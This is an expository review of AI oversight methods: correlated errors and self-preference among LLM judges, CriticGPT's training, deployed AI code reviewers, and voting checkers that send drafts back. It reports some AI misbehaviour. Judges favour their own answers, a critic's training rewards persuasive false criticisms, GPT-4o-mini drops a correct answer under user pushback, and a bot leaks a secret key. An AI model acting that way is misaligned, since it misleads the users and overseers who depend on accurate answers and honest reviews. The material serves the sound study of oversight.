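Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out every question that only one of the two models got wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They call the measure CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

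A model gives each option a probability, and observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities. Using probabilities avoids treating a 51% preference for one option as the opposite of a 49% preference. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and every question has k options, then:

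expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions, each gets 80 right, and both are always certain of their answers. Their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.653. If both are right on 68 questions and both are wrong on 8, choosing the same wrong option on 7 of those 8, they agree on 75 questions. CAPA is then (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.28. If they chose different wrong options on all 8, they would agree on only 68 questions, and CAPA would be 0.08. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a negative score means they agree less.

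Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model only with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the group, the more similar its models' mistakes were. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main cause. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

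### Measurements on newer models

The models in both 2025 studies are now old, but newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. The models were 91–93% accurate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean independence and 1 would mean that they always erred on the same pairs. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

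Using judges from different companies did not visibly reduce shared errors. Among the study's six frontier judges, the average error correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 among the three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open model was only 0.07, but the small models were right on just 66% of the pairs, so using them for their independence would add many new errors. Hossain and colleagues looked for a cause by adjusting for how hard the small models found each pair, but this left the frontier correlation almost unchanged. Further training on preferences, which commercial models also go through, slightly lowered the correlation among small judges, so this training alone is not a good explanation.

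The overlap can be much higher in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models all failed together far more often than the correlation between pairs would predict, which makes voting on answers less reliable.

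### Faulty questions and answer keys

These studies count an answer as wrong when it differs from the answer key, but keys contain mistakes too. If the key is wrong and every model is right, the study records a shared mistake.

A few such questions can greatly raise the measured error correlation when the models are accurate. If two judges err independently on 5% of pairs each, and the key is wrong for 3% of the pairs, the judges will seem to err together on about 3% of the pairs, and their error correlation will be 0.33 instead of 0. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But their test used small judges that were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few extra label errors had little effect on the correlation. The test is therefore weak evidence about judges with 92%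 accuracy, and errors in the key may account for some of the 0.56 correlation.

The most direct evidence that models make the same mistakes comes from *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems. To check whether the answer key was at fault when two Qwen models were marked wrong in the same way, *Physics* had 157 of the reference answers derived again from scratch. This turned up eight suspected errors in the key, of which a second verifier confirmed six. The key was therefore wrong in about 4% of the cases, and in nearly all the others the two models had made the same mistake.

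*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for rough numerical estimates, such as how many litres of water a city uses in a day. The errors of 15 small models had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures robust to outliers. An audit found possible label errors in 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

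When models agree on an answer marked wrong, an error in the answer key is a more plausible explanation if the models are strong or the questions are poor. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 8.9% of them, every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option, and it differed from the key. A separate study using new human labels found annotation errors at about the same rate. The two studies may not have flagged the same questions, but the similar rates are a reason not to count all of these cases as shared model mistakes.

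Some disputed questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, are faulty, while others reflect errors that models share. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three by hand and found one with independent evidence of a wrong key, one that was ambiguous and one that listed the same wrong option twice. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA problems, and the paper counts four of these as genuine errors. In one of the four, all the models made the same assumption about an accelerating object and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. In another, they gave an energy per mole where the key gave it per gram, which is arguably a misreading rather than a gap in their chemistry. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question whose key is B although all four models tested answered D. Their agreement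 doesn't show whether the models or the key are right, because an error from shared training would look the same as a faulty key.

Careless question-writing can't explain shared errors on forecasting questions, since events determine the answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among people. The comparison is loose because the human figures come from earlier research. A surprising event also makes sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they worked independently.

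### What shared errors do to a judge's scores

A judge without an answer key has to compare each answer with its own. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the key and marking the other models against them. Suppose the judge is right on 80 questions out of 100, and a weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and none of the other 20. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so the judge marks 12 wrong answers as correct. The weaker model then scores 72% instead of 60%.

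A judge gives scores that are too low to models more accurate than itself, because it marks down their correct answers on questions it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found both inflated scores and scores that were too low for every judge they tested on Helm. Models from the judge's own company sometimes got especially inflated scores. A ranking based on these scores makes the models look closer in accuracy than they are and underrates the strongest model the most.

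Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' full answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing the answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. The formats differ, so the gap between 41% and 71% does not precisely measure the judge's leniency, but the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order.

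Across all the models, judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, so similarity accounted for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy didn't explain. Similarity influenced small judges more than large ones. Some leaderboards exclude a model from contests it judges, but this is evidently not enough to make the contests fair, because models similar to the judge still have an advantage.

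Employers who screen applicants with LLMs are also using them as judges, and an applicant rejected by one firm may hope that another will judge them differently. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be due to unfair exclusion.

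In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person and each applicant could accept one offer. Applicants who found work did better on average when all the firms used the same model, because those it rated highest received several offers and could choose the firm they liked most. Firms got the best applicants by using the latest models, which were more accurate than randomly selected models but also more correlated. Accuracy therefore mattered more to the firms than diversity, but an applicant whom the models underrate would have had a better chance with more varied screening.

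### When a judge prefers its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output, or that of similar models, higher than it deserves. It is hard to identify because a judge that ranks its own answer first may be biased or may have written the best answer.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified self-preference from bias by using mathematics, factual questions and short programs, all with known answers. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being told who had written which. Each comparison ran twice, with the order reversed the second time, to cancel out position bias. When exactly one of the two answers was right, the researchers could check whether the judge had picked it.

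When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually right. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it preferred its own answer, and the figure for Llama-3.3-70B was similar. For factual questions and programming, the two models' figures were between 81% and 89%. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its competitor was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. In such cases, stronger models chose their own answers more often than weaker ones did.

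The two results are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose it wrote the right answer in 95 of 100 such comparisons, and it prefers its own answer in 94 of those and in 4 of the other 5. Then 96% of its self-preference is justified, yet it has missed four of its five mistakes. This hardly matters when ranking competitors, but it makes the model almost useless for catching its own errors.

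Even the 86% may not be due to favouritism. A model that wrongly calculates an answer as 42 will probably accept 42 no matter who wrote it. Testing for favouritism would require showing the model the same wrong answer written by another model and checking whether it accepts that answer less often. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because hiding the author's name might reduce favouritism but cannot correct the model's own error.

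Most real answers are not simply right or wrong, so other studies need a different standard of merit. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes a separate "gold" judgment as a stand-in for an answer's real quality, and subtracts it from the score the judge gives its own answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compare judges with each other. They had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that American physicians had asked in the course of their work. All eight models then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. The measure of bias for an answer is:

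bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the bias is +2. Because both placings are of the same answer, a model that writes well is not counted as biased just for ranking its own answer highly. The average bias was +1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), which is a lot in a list of eight. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including those whose answers the panel ranked among the worst. The bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the judges ranked conversations with simulated patients instead of single answers.

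The seven other judges are not a neutral standard. One comes from the same company as the model that wrote the answers, and if it also favours that model's answers, the true bias is larger than the measured one. On the other hand, each model may write and judge by its own standard for a good medical answer, such as how much detail to include. The measured bias would then reflect different preferences, and comparing judges cannot show which preferences are better for patients. A benchmark with a single judge would still favour models that share that judge's preferences.

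### What instructions can change

A better prompt is the easiest remedy to try, but the results are discouraging. In the main experiment, Ansari and colleagues told the judges to score accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness before ranking the answers. On 100 of the questions, they also tried asking only for a ranking by overall quality. The judges preferred their own answers in both cases. Pombal and colleagues, whom Ansari and colleagues cite, found self-preference even with yes-or-no criteria, which leave less room for subjective judgment.

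Naming the author of each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. A judge that favoured its own brand should have become more biased when it saw the labels, so the preference probably comes from the content or style of the answers. Removing the names, the usual precaution, therefore does little to protect a comparison.

Giving judges different types of prompts did not make them more independent. Hossain and colleagues asked small judge models either to choose between two answers directly or to grade each answer before comparing them. On RewardBench, two judges with the same type of prompt were no more correlated than two with different types.

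Asking for more reasoning worked better. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict. A judge that works through the problem again may find the error in its first attempt.

A prompt can still make a judge stricter overall, such as by telling it to reject any answer it does not rate as clearly correct. This should catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. It will not catch a mistake the judge shares, because the judge will rate that answer as clearly correct. Kim and colleagues recommend instead measuring the judge's leniency on questions with known answers, separately for each pair of judge and generator. In the example above, this test would show that the judge overrates the weaker model by 12 points. That correction would not apply to another generator, which would share a different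 set of errors with the judge.

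## Training a model to criticise another's code

Song's reviewers were general-purpose models with a prompt that told them what to look for. A developer can also train a model specifically to find faults, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the training step by step. The model is long out of date, but the problems its developers ran into still affect the code reviewers that companies sell today.

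OpenAI wanted the critic to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The first model is then trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook a bug, the training rewards buggy code. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) had found that people noticed flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's criticism.

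### How CriticGPT learned

A contractor takes a question to ChatGPT and the Python code it wrote in reply, edits the code to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if a reviewer had caught it. For example, one program had to make several separate empty lists. The contractor changed a line so that it made a single list under several labels, and an item added under one label then appeared under all of them. Contractors could test their bugs on an existing critic, and OpenAI asked for bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

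The same contractor then compares four criticisms of the altered code, three written by models and one that is the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rates each from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it names the inserted bug, misses any other serious problem, or includes a trivial or invented complaint. The contractor also gives each criticism an overall rating, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict how the criticisms would rank on it. OpenAI then used PPO, a standard algorithm, to adjust the critic in many small steps so that its criticisms scored higher with the reward model.

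Inserting bugs is expensive, but it makes the ratings more reliable. Many ordinary answers contain no serious bug, and raters may not be able to tell whether a critic's obscure claim about such an answer is true. Raters agreed more often about which criticism was better when they knew of a specific bug. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without inserted bugs. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 rather than people judged that comparison.

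### Why a critic that finds more bugs also invents more

Each extra comment a critic makes may identify a real bug or a false one. Suppose a critic finds five possible bugs in a program, with an 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10% chance of being real. If it reports only the first two, it will report on average 1.4 real bugs and 0.6 false ones. If it reports all five, those averages rise to 2.1 and 2.9, so its recall rises by half but its precision falls from 70% to 42%.

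One of the published examples shows both kinds of comment. A program had to refuse access to files outside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that files in a similarly named folder would pass the check. It also greatly overstated a minor point by warning that opening files only for reading could create vulnerabilities.

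Reinforcement learning by itself made the critic cautious. On natural bugs it was more precise than ChatGPT but could be less thorough. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, which makes the critic write more comments and then selects among the results. Every comment has to begin with a quotation from the code. The program makes the critic start a quotation, samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes each of those continue with another quotation. Four rounds produce 28 candidate criticisms, and the program picks the one with the highest total:

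total = reward model's score + length modifier × number of comments

Suppose a criticism with two comments has a reward score of 1.5, and one with five comments has a score of 0.9. Adding a length modifier of 0.1 per comment gives the short one the higher total, 1.7 against 1.4. With a modifier of 0.3, the long one has the higher total, 2.4 against 2.1. OpenAI could therefore choose the balance between reward score and length after training, and the four settings it tried gave an average of two, three, four and five comments. McAleese and colleagues used the setting with four for most of their results. They did not know which would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate set of ratings for each setting.

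### The critic, the contractor and the two together

The human reviewers came from among the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on a review, and could run the code. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did, and so did ChatGPT when simply prompted to review the code. Raters preferred model-written criticisms of this code to human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they did not know some of the Python libraries, but they say some people could surely outperform the models.

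The advantage was smaller on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a contractor's in 62.8% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. They preferred a contractor working with CriticGPT to a contractor working alone 60.4% of the time. The paper's 69% confidence intervals extend two to three points either way. The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide but still above 50%.

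In the teams, each contractor started from CriticGPT's draft and could edit it. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they mostly filtered out false positives. Consistent with this, teams were more thorough than contractors alone but no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, and they invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT but more than unaided contractors. A team working this way is useful when false alarms are a concern, but it adds little for catching bugs that the critic missed.

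McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor checked the answer again with the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without a criticism gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. Part of the difference may come from CriticGPT selecting the more suspicious answers, and part from contractors seeing real problems they would otherwise have missed. Some contractors may also have believed a criticism that was wrong.

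### Inserted bugs and natural ones

A critic trained on inserted bugs may learn to find only the kinds of bug that people like to insert. McAleese and colleagues saw some of this in CriticGPT, which learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to spot.

But the training did improve performance on natural bugs. Even before the search method was added, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on them than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training on ordinary ChatGPT data, which is the fairest comparison. The critics trained without inserted bugs also did worse on natural ones, so removing the artificial examples would not have solved the problem.

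However, a person had already noticed every bug in the natural set, so the test provides little evidence about bugs that people overlook, where a critic is most needed. A smaller experiment covered such bugs, using difficult problems from programming competitions. Contractors saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, with a criticism of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. The criticisms made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing time, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems and the critic wrote only one criticism per solution. The critic was also an early version without the search method. The training evidently carried over to ordinary slips, but there is no good evidence that it carried over to bugs that people find difficult.

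### A critic that learns to persuade

Another objection is that CriticGPT's training rewarded criticisms that contractors were likely to prefer, and a contractor may prefer a confident claim that is false. A critic could then improve its score by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate. False criticisms can mislead the raters a critic assists, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing bugs that a model had invented.

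Inserting bugs only partly solves the problem of judging criticism. A contractor who put a bug into the code can easily tell whether a criticism names it, but has no known answers against which to check the criticism's other comments. Most of the paper's results also come from contractors' ratings, so a more persuasive critic would have looked better even if it was no more accurate. The competition experiment avoided this problem by using tests to determine which solution was right, and the critic did not help in that experiment.

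Later researchers stopped using human raters to reward the critic. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the critic's feedback to a second model, which used it to correct its code, and rewarded the critic according to how well the corrections worked. The critic would get no reward for a plausible but wrong comment if the corrected program still failed. On difficult programming benchmarks, repeated rounds of criticism and correction improved results by up to 106.1%, which would raise a 10% pass rate to about 21%.

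*Critique-Coder* (2025) instead rewards a model when its verdict on a solution matches a known verdict. This is simpler, but the model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether programs will pass their tests and to give a short diagnosis. The code-writing model uses this feedback only when the critic's predictions agree with the test results for the current group of programs.

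These methods largely remove the incentive to impress a rater, but they need code with tests. Tests can't show whether a design will be hard to maintain or whether the programmer misunderstood what the customer wanted, so people still have to decide whether the critic is right about such problems.

### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

OpenAI later trained a reviewer for everyday use as part of Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. CriticGPT was given a question and a short piece of code. The new reviewer can search the whole code repository and run programs, which helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Better information can improve both recall and precision in this way, while making more comments can raise recall only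 by lowering precision.

Where they did have to choose, Trębacz and colleagues put precision first, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want a comment to appear only if its expected value is positive:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. If missing a real bug would waste an hour, a comment is worth making when it has more than a one-in-three chance of being correct. If missing the bug would waste only 15 minutes, that chance must exceed 83%. A reviewer can therefore reasonably mention a doubtful security hole and leave out a doubtful spelling mistake. OpenAI accepts more false alarms when it trains models to write code, because automated checks there should catch as many errors as possible.

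OpenAI's programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. They do so for 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but the gap deserves attention because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. In a separate test on known bugs, the share that the reviewer found also fell faster on Codex's code than on human code when it had less computing time. That test used bugs that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, so it could not measure how many bugs Codex both writes and overlooks.

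### How often developers act on the comments

Published acceptance rates vary widely, partly because they count different things. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counts a comment as useful if a person marks it as resolved or says it has been dealt with. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an early deployment at the appliance maker Beko, also reports resolved comments. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a programmer can apply a suggested edit or close a discussion without fixing the fault.

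Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, apply a stricter test by checking whether a suggestion reached the final code. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) checks whether code changes followed valid comments. The company Cursor sells a reviewer called Bugbot. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao compares it with its competitors by having an LLM judge whether programmers had addressed each comment before merging the code.

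| Source | Reviewer | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | Bugbot | Comment addressed before merging | 78% |
| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | Tool at Beko | Comment resolved | 73.8% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot, Cursor and Codex | Marked or described as resolved | 71% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex, inside OpenAI | Author changes the code | 52.7% |
| Zhao | GitHub Copilot | Comment addressed before merging | 47% |
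| Zhao | Codex, public projects | Comment addressed before merging | 45% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 16 AI reviewers | Suggestion adopted into the code | 16.6% |
| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | Several AI tools | Valid comment leads to a change | 0.9–19.2% |

In both studies that compare AI comments with human ones, programmers acted on the human comments far more often. Zhong and colleagues found that programmers adopted 56.5% of human suggestions, more than three times the rate for AI. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, 60% of valid human comments led to changes. Some of the tools in these studies are old, and AI reviewers have improved. Cursor reports that programmers resolved 52% of Bugbot's findings in July 2025 and over 70% in January 2026, while findings per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7. If Bugbot had only become more selective about what it reported, the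 share resolved would have risen but findings per review would have fallen, so it probably got better at reviewing code.

Zhao treats the unresolved comments as false positives, but programmers also ignore correct comments. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that the most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the programmer had chosen the design on purpose. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had received a reply, so most have no recorded reason. Comments were also more likely to be resolved if they included a ready-made code suggestion, and less likely if they were long.

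Acceptance also doesn't prove that a comment improved the code. In Zhong and colleagues' study, the AI suggestions that programmers adopted increased the code's size and complexity more than adopted human suggestions did. The increase may sometimes be needed to handle an extra case correctly, but it also leaves more code to maintain.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) instead reports how often engineers rejected findings. The product it describes sends several agents to look for bugs, then has them verify the findings to remove false positives. The share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Precision could still be below 99%, because an engineer may ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

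### What false alarms cost

Anthropic's review takes about 20 minutes on average and typically costs $15 to $25, but the time people spend on the comments may be a greater burden. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as OpenAI's post, Trębacz describes comments on her own code that she first thought were wrong, and recalls working for an hour before discovering that Codex was right. Even experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Correct comments therefore take time to check too, and a programmer who has seen many false alarms is less likely to spend that time.

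At Beko, each correction triggered a new review, and one programmer complained that the later comments were often redundant. Suggested corrections can also slow people down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes Meta's randomised trials of a tool that writes code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Showing these changes to the reviewers made reviews substantially slower, because someone has to read even the correct suggestions.

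Fewer false alarms may lead programmers to treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz says this has already begun at OpenAI, although monitoring of the problems that remain after review does not yet suggest a serious effect. She also thinks programmers' reactions could provide more training data. The reviewer would then have many more examples of natural bugs than contractors could supply, but it would again be rewarded for convincing people, including those who no longer check its comments carefully.

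## Several checkers that vote and send answers back

One way to prevent a customer-service chatbot from giving wrong answers is to have several checkers vote on each draft before the customer sees it, and to make the chatbot write another if too few approve. OpenAI's code reviewer writes comments and leaves the decision to a programmer, but a customer-service chatbot has no person to read comments on its drafts. Its mistakes can be expensive. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for a discount that its chatbot had promised by mistake.

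Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), call this method Repeated Checking with Regeneration. The generator writes a draft, and n checkers each vote to approve or reject it. If at least k approve, the draft goes out. Otherwise the generator starts again from the original request, and the checkers vote on the new draft. The checkers can all be copies of one model with the same instructions, because a model's output is partly random and the copies may reach different verdicts on the same text. Each checker votes without seeing the others' votes, so one checker's mistake cannot influence the rest.

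### How many bad answers get through

The process is a Markov chain, which means that what happens next depends only on the current state and not on how many drafts have already failed. Each draft has three possible outcomes: a good answer goes out, a bad answer goes out, or the generator starts again. Let b be the share of drafts that are bad, and let P(good) and P(bad) be the chances that a good or a bad draft gets enough approvals. Starting again only repeats the same odds, so the share of bad answers among those accepted is:

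failure rate = b × P(bad) / [b × P(bad) + (1 − b) × P(good)]

The denominator is the chance that any one draft is accepted, and 1 divided by it is the average number of drafts. If each checker approves a draft with probability a, independently of the others, the chance of at least k approvals is:

P = sum from i = k to n of C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i checkers out of n. When all the checkers must approve, the sum reduces to aⁿ.

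In the earlier example, 80% of answers are good, and each checker passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Two independent checkers both pass a good answer 81% of the time and a bad one 9% of the time, which gives the same 2.7% failure rate as before. The table adds a third checker and a pair that share mistakes.

| Checkers (all must approve) | Good and accepted, per 100 drafts | Bad and accepted, per 100 drafts | Failure rate | Average drafts |
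|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 72.0 | 6.0 | 7.7% | 1.3 |
| Two, independent | 64.8 | 1.8 | 2.7% | 1.5 |
| Three, independent | 58.3 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.7 |
| Two, with shared mistakes | 64.8 | 4.2 | 6.1% | 1.4 |

In the last row, the second checker passes 70% of the bad answers that the first one passed, instead of 30%, so most of the benefit disappears. Testing each checker separately would not reveal this, because the second checker could still pass 30% of all bad answers if it passed only about 13% of those that the first one rejected. The useful test is to run the second checker on the bad answers that the first one passed. If it passes 90% of them, the same as its rate for good answers, it contributes nothing, and if it passes more than 90%, it raises the failure rate.

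When checkers share mistakes, reaching a low failure rate also takes more checkers and more drafts. Suppose three in seven bad answers are convincing enough to have a 70% chance of passing each checker, and the rest never pass. Each checker still passes 30% of bad answers overall, but getting the failure rate below 1% takes ten checkers, compared with three if their mistakes were independent. Ten checkers also reject many good answers, so the generator needs an average of 3.6 drafts.

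### Two tests of the method

Watts and Sokol tried the method on two tasks, each a single prompt they knew caused trouble. In the mathematics task, GPT-4o-mini had to find the positive value of p for which the two roots of x² + px + 12 = 0 differ by exactly 1. The model nearly always found the correct answer, 7. A scripted user then replied that the answer was probably 5, and the model's next answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. The checkers were also GPT-4o-mini, but they saw only the problem and the final answer, so the user's objection could not influence them.

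In the password task, a customer-service bot running on the older GPT-3.5 had to keep an employee access key secret. One trick question made it reveal something about the key in 11 of 50 trials. The checkers read both the customer's message and the bot's reply.

To choose n and k, Watts and Sokol collected 50 votes on each sample draft and measured how often checkers approved good and bad ones. They also measured c, the cost of one check as a multiple of the cost of one draft. The average cost of an accepted answer, again in drafts, is:

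cost = (1 + n × c) / (chance that a draft is accepted)

A short program then calculates the failure rate and cost for every combination of n and k, and discards any combination if another has both a lower failure rate and a lower cost. The user picks the cheapest remaining combination that meets the target failure rate. For the password task, for example, requiring approval from all three checkers would reduce the failure rate to about 0.2%, at 7.7 times the cost of an unchecked answer.

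Using only the average approval rates makes the method look safer than it is, because some bad drafts are more convincing than others, and those are the ones that survive a vote. Watts and Sokol therefore also made a draft-by-draft estimate, which gives each sampled draft its own approval rate. This accounts for mistakes the checkers share, since when one copy of the model wrongly approves a draft, the others tend to approve it too.

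They then ran each system with six checkers until it had accepted 1,000 answers.

| | Mathematics | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts without checking | 62% | 22% |
| Checker approves a good draft | 72.9% | 95.3% |
| Checker approves a bad draft | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| Cost of one check, in drafts | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| Failure rate predicted from averages | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Failure rate predicted draft by draft | 17.2% | 4.2% |
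| Measured failure rate | 15.6% | 3.2% |

Both predictions were close. The 95% confidence intervals run from 13.4% to 17.8% for mathematics and from 2.3% to 4.5% for the password. The mathematics system needed 2,405 drafts, while the password system needed 1,137 and wrongly rejected one of them.

The 2026 paper says that four of the six checkers had to approve, but this seems to be a mistake, because its predictions follow from the formulas only if three approvals were enough. In Watts and Sokol's 2024 version, which covers only the password task, the threshold k counted disapprovals, and four of those sent a draft back. The mathematics system accepted 42% of its drafts, which is close to the formula's 43% for three approvals and well above its 31% for four. Requiring four approvals would change the predictions considerably. The predicted failure rate would be 3.7% for mathematics and 0.4%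 for the password, and an accepted mathematics answer would use the resources of 8.8 drafts instead of about 6.5.

A system can save money by running the checkers one at a time and stopping as soon as the result is certain. It can also use a cheaper model for the checks, which account for most of the cost when there are many of them.

### The claim that failures fall exponentially

Watts and Sokol prove that, under one condition, the failure rate falls at least exponentially as the cost rises. Suppose that 95% of checkers would approve the most convincing good draft and 80% would approve the most convincing bad one. Set the threshold between the two, at 90%. As the number of checkers grows, the share that approve a draft gets closer to its true rate, so the good draft almost always passes. The chance that the bad draft passes shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where, for a threshold t and an approval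 rate q:

D = t × ln(t/q) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − t)/(1 − q))

Here D is 0.037, so making failures ten times rarer takes about 63 more checkers. If only 30% of checkers would approve the most convincing bad draft, D would be 0.79 and three more checkers would be enough. The cost of checking a draft rises in proportion to the number of checkers, so the failure rate falls exponentially as cost increases.

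On the draft-by-draft estimate, each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes an extra 9.9 drafts in the mathematics task and 13.4 in the password task. Extrapolating from these rates, Watts and Sokol calculate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would take 109 times as many drafts as an unchecked answer in the mathematics task and 160 times as many in the password task.

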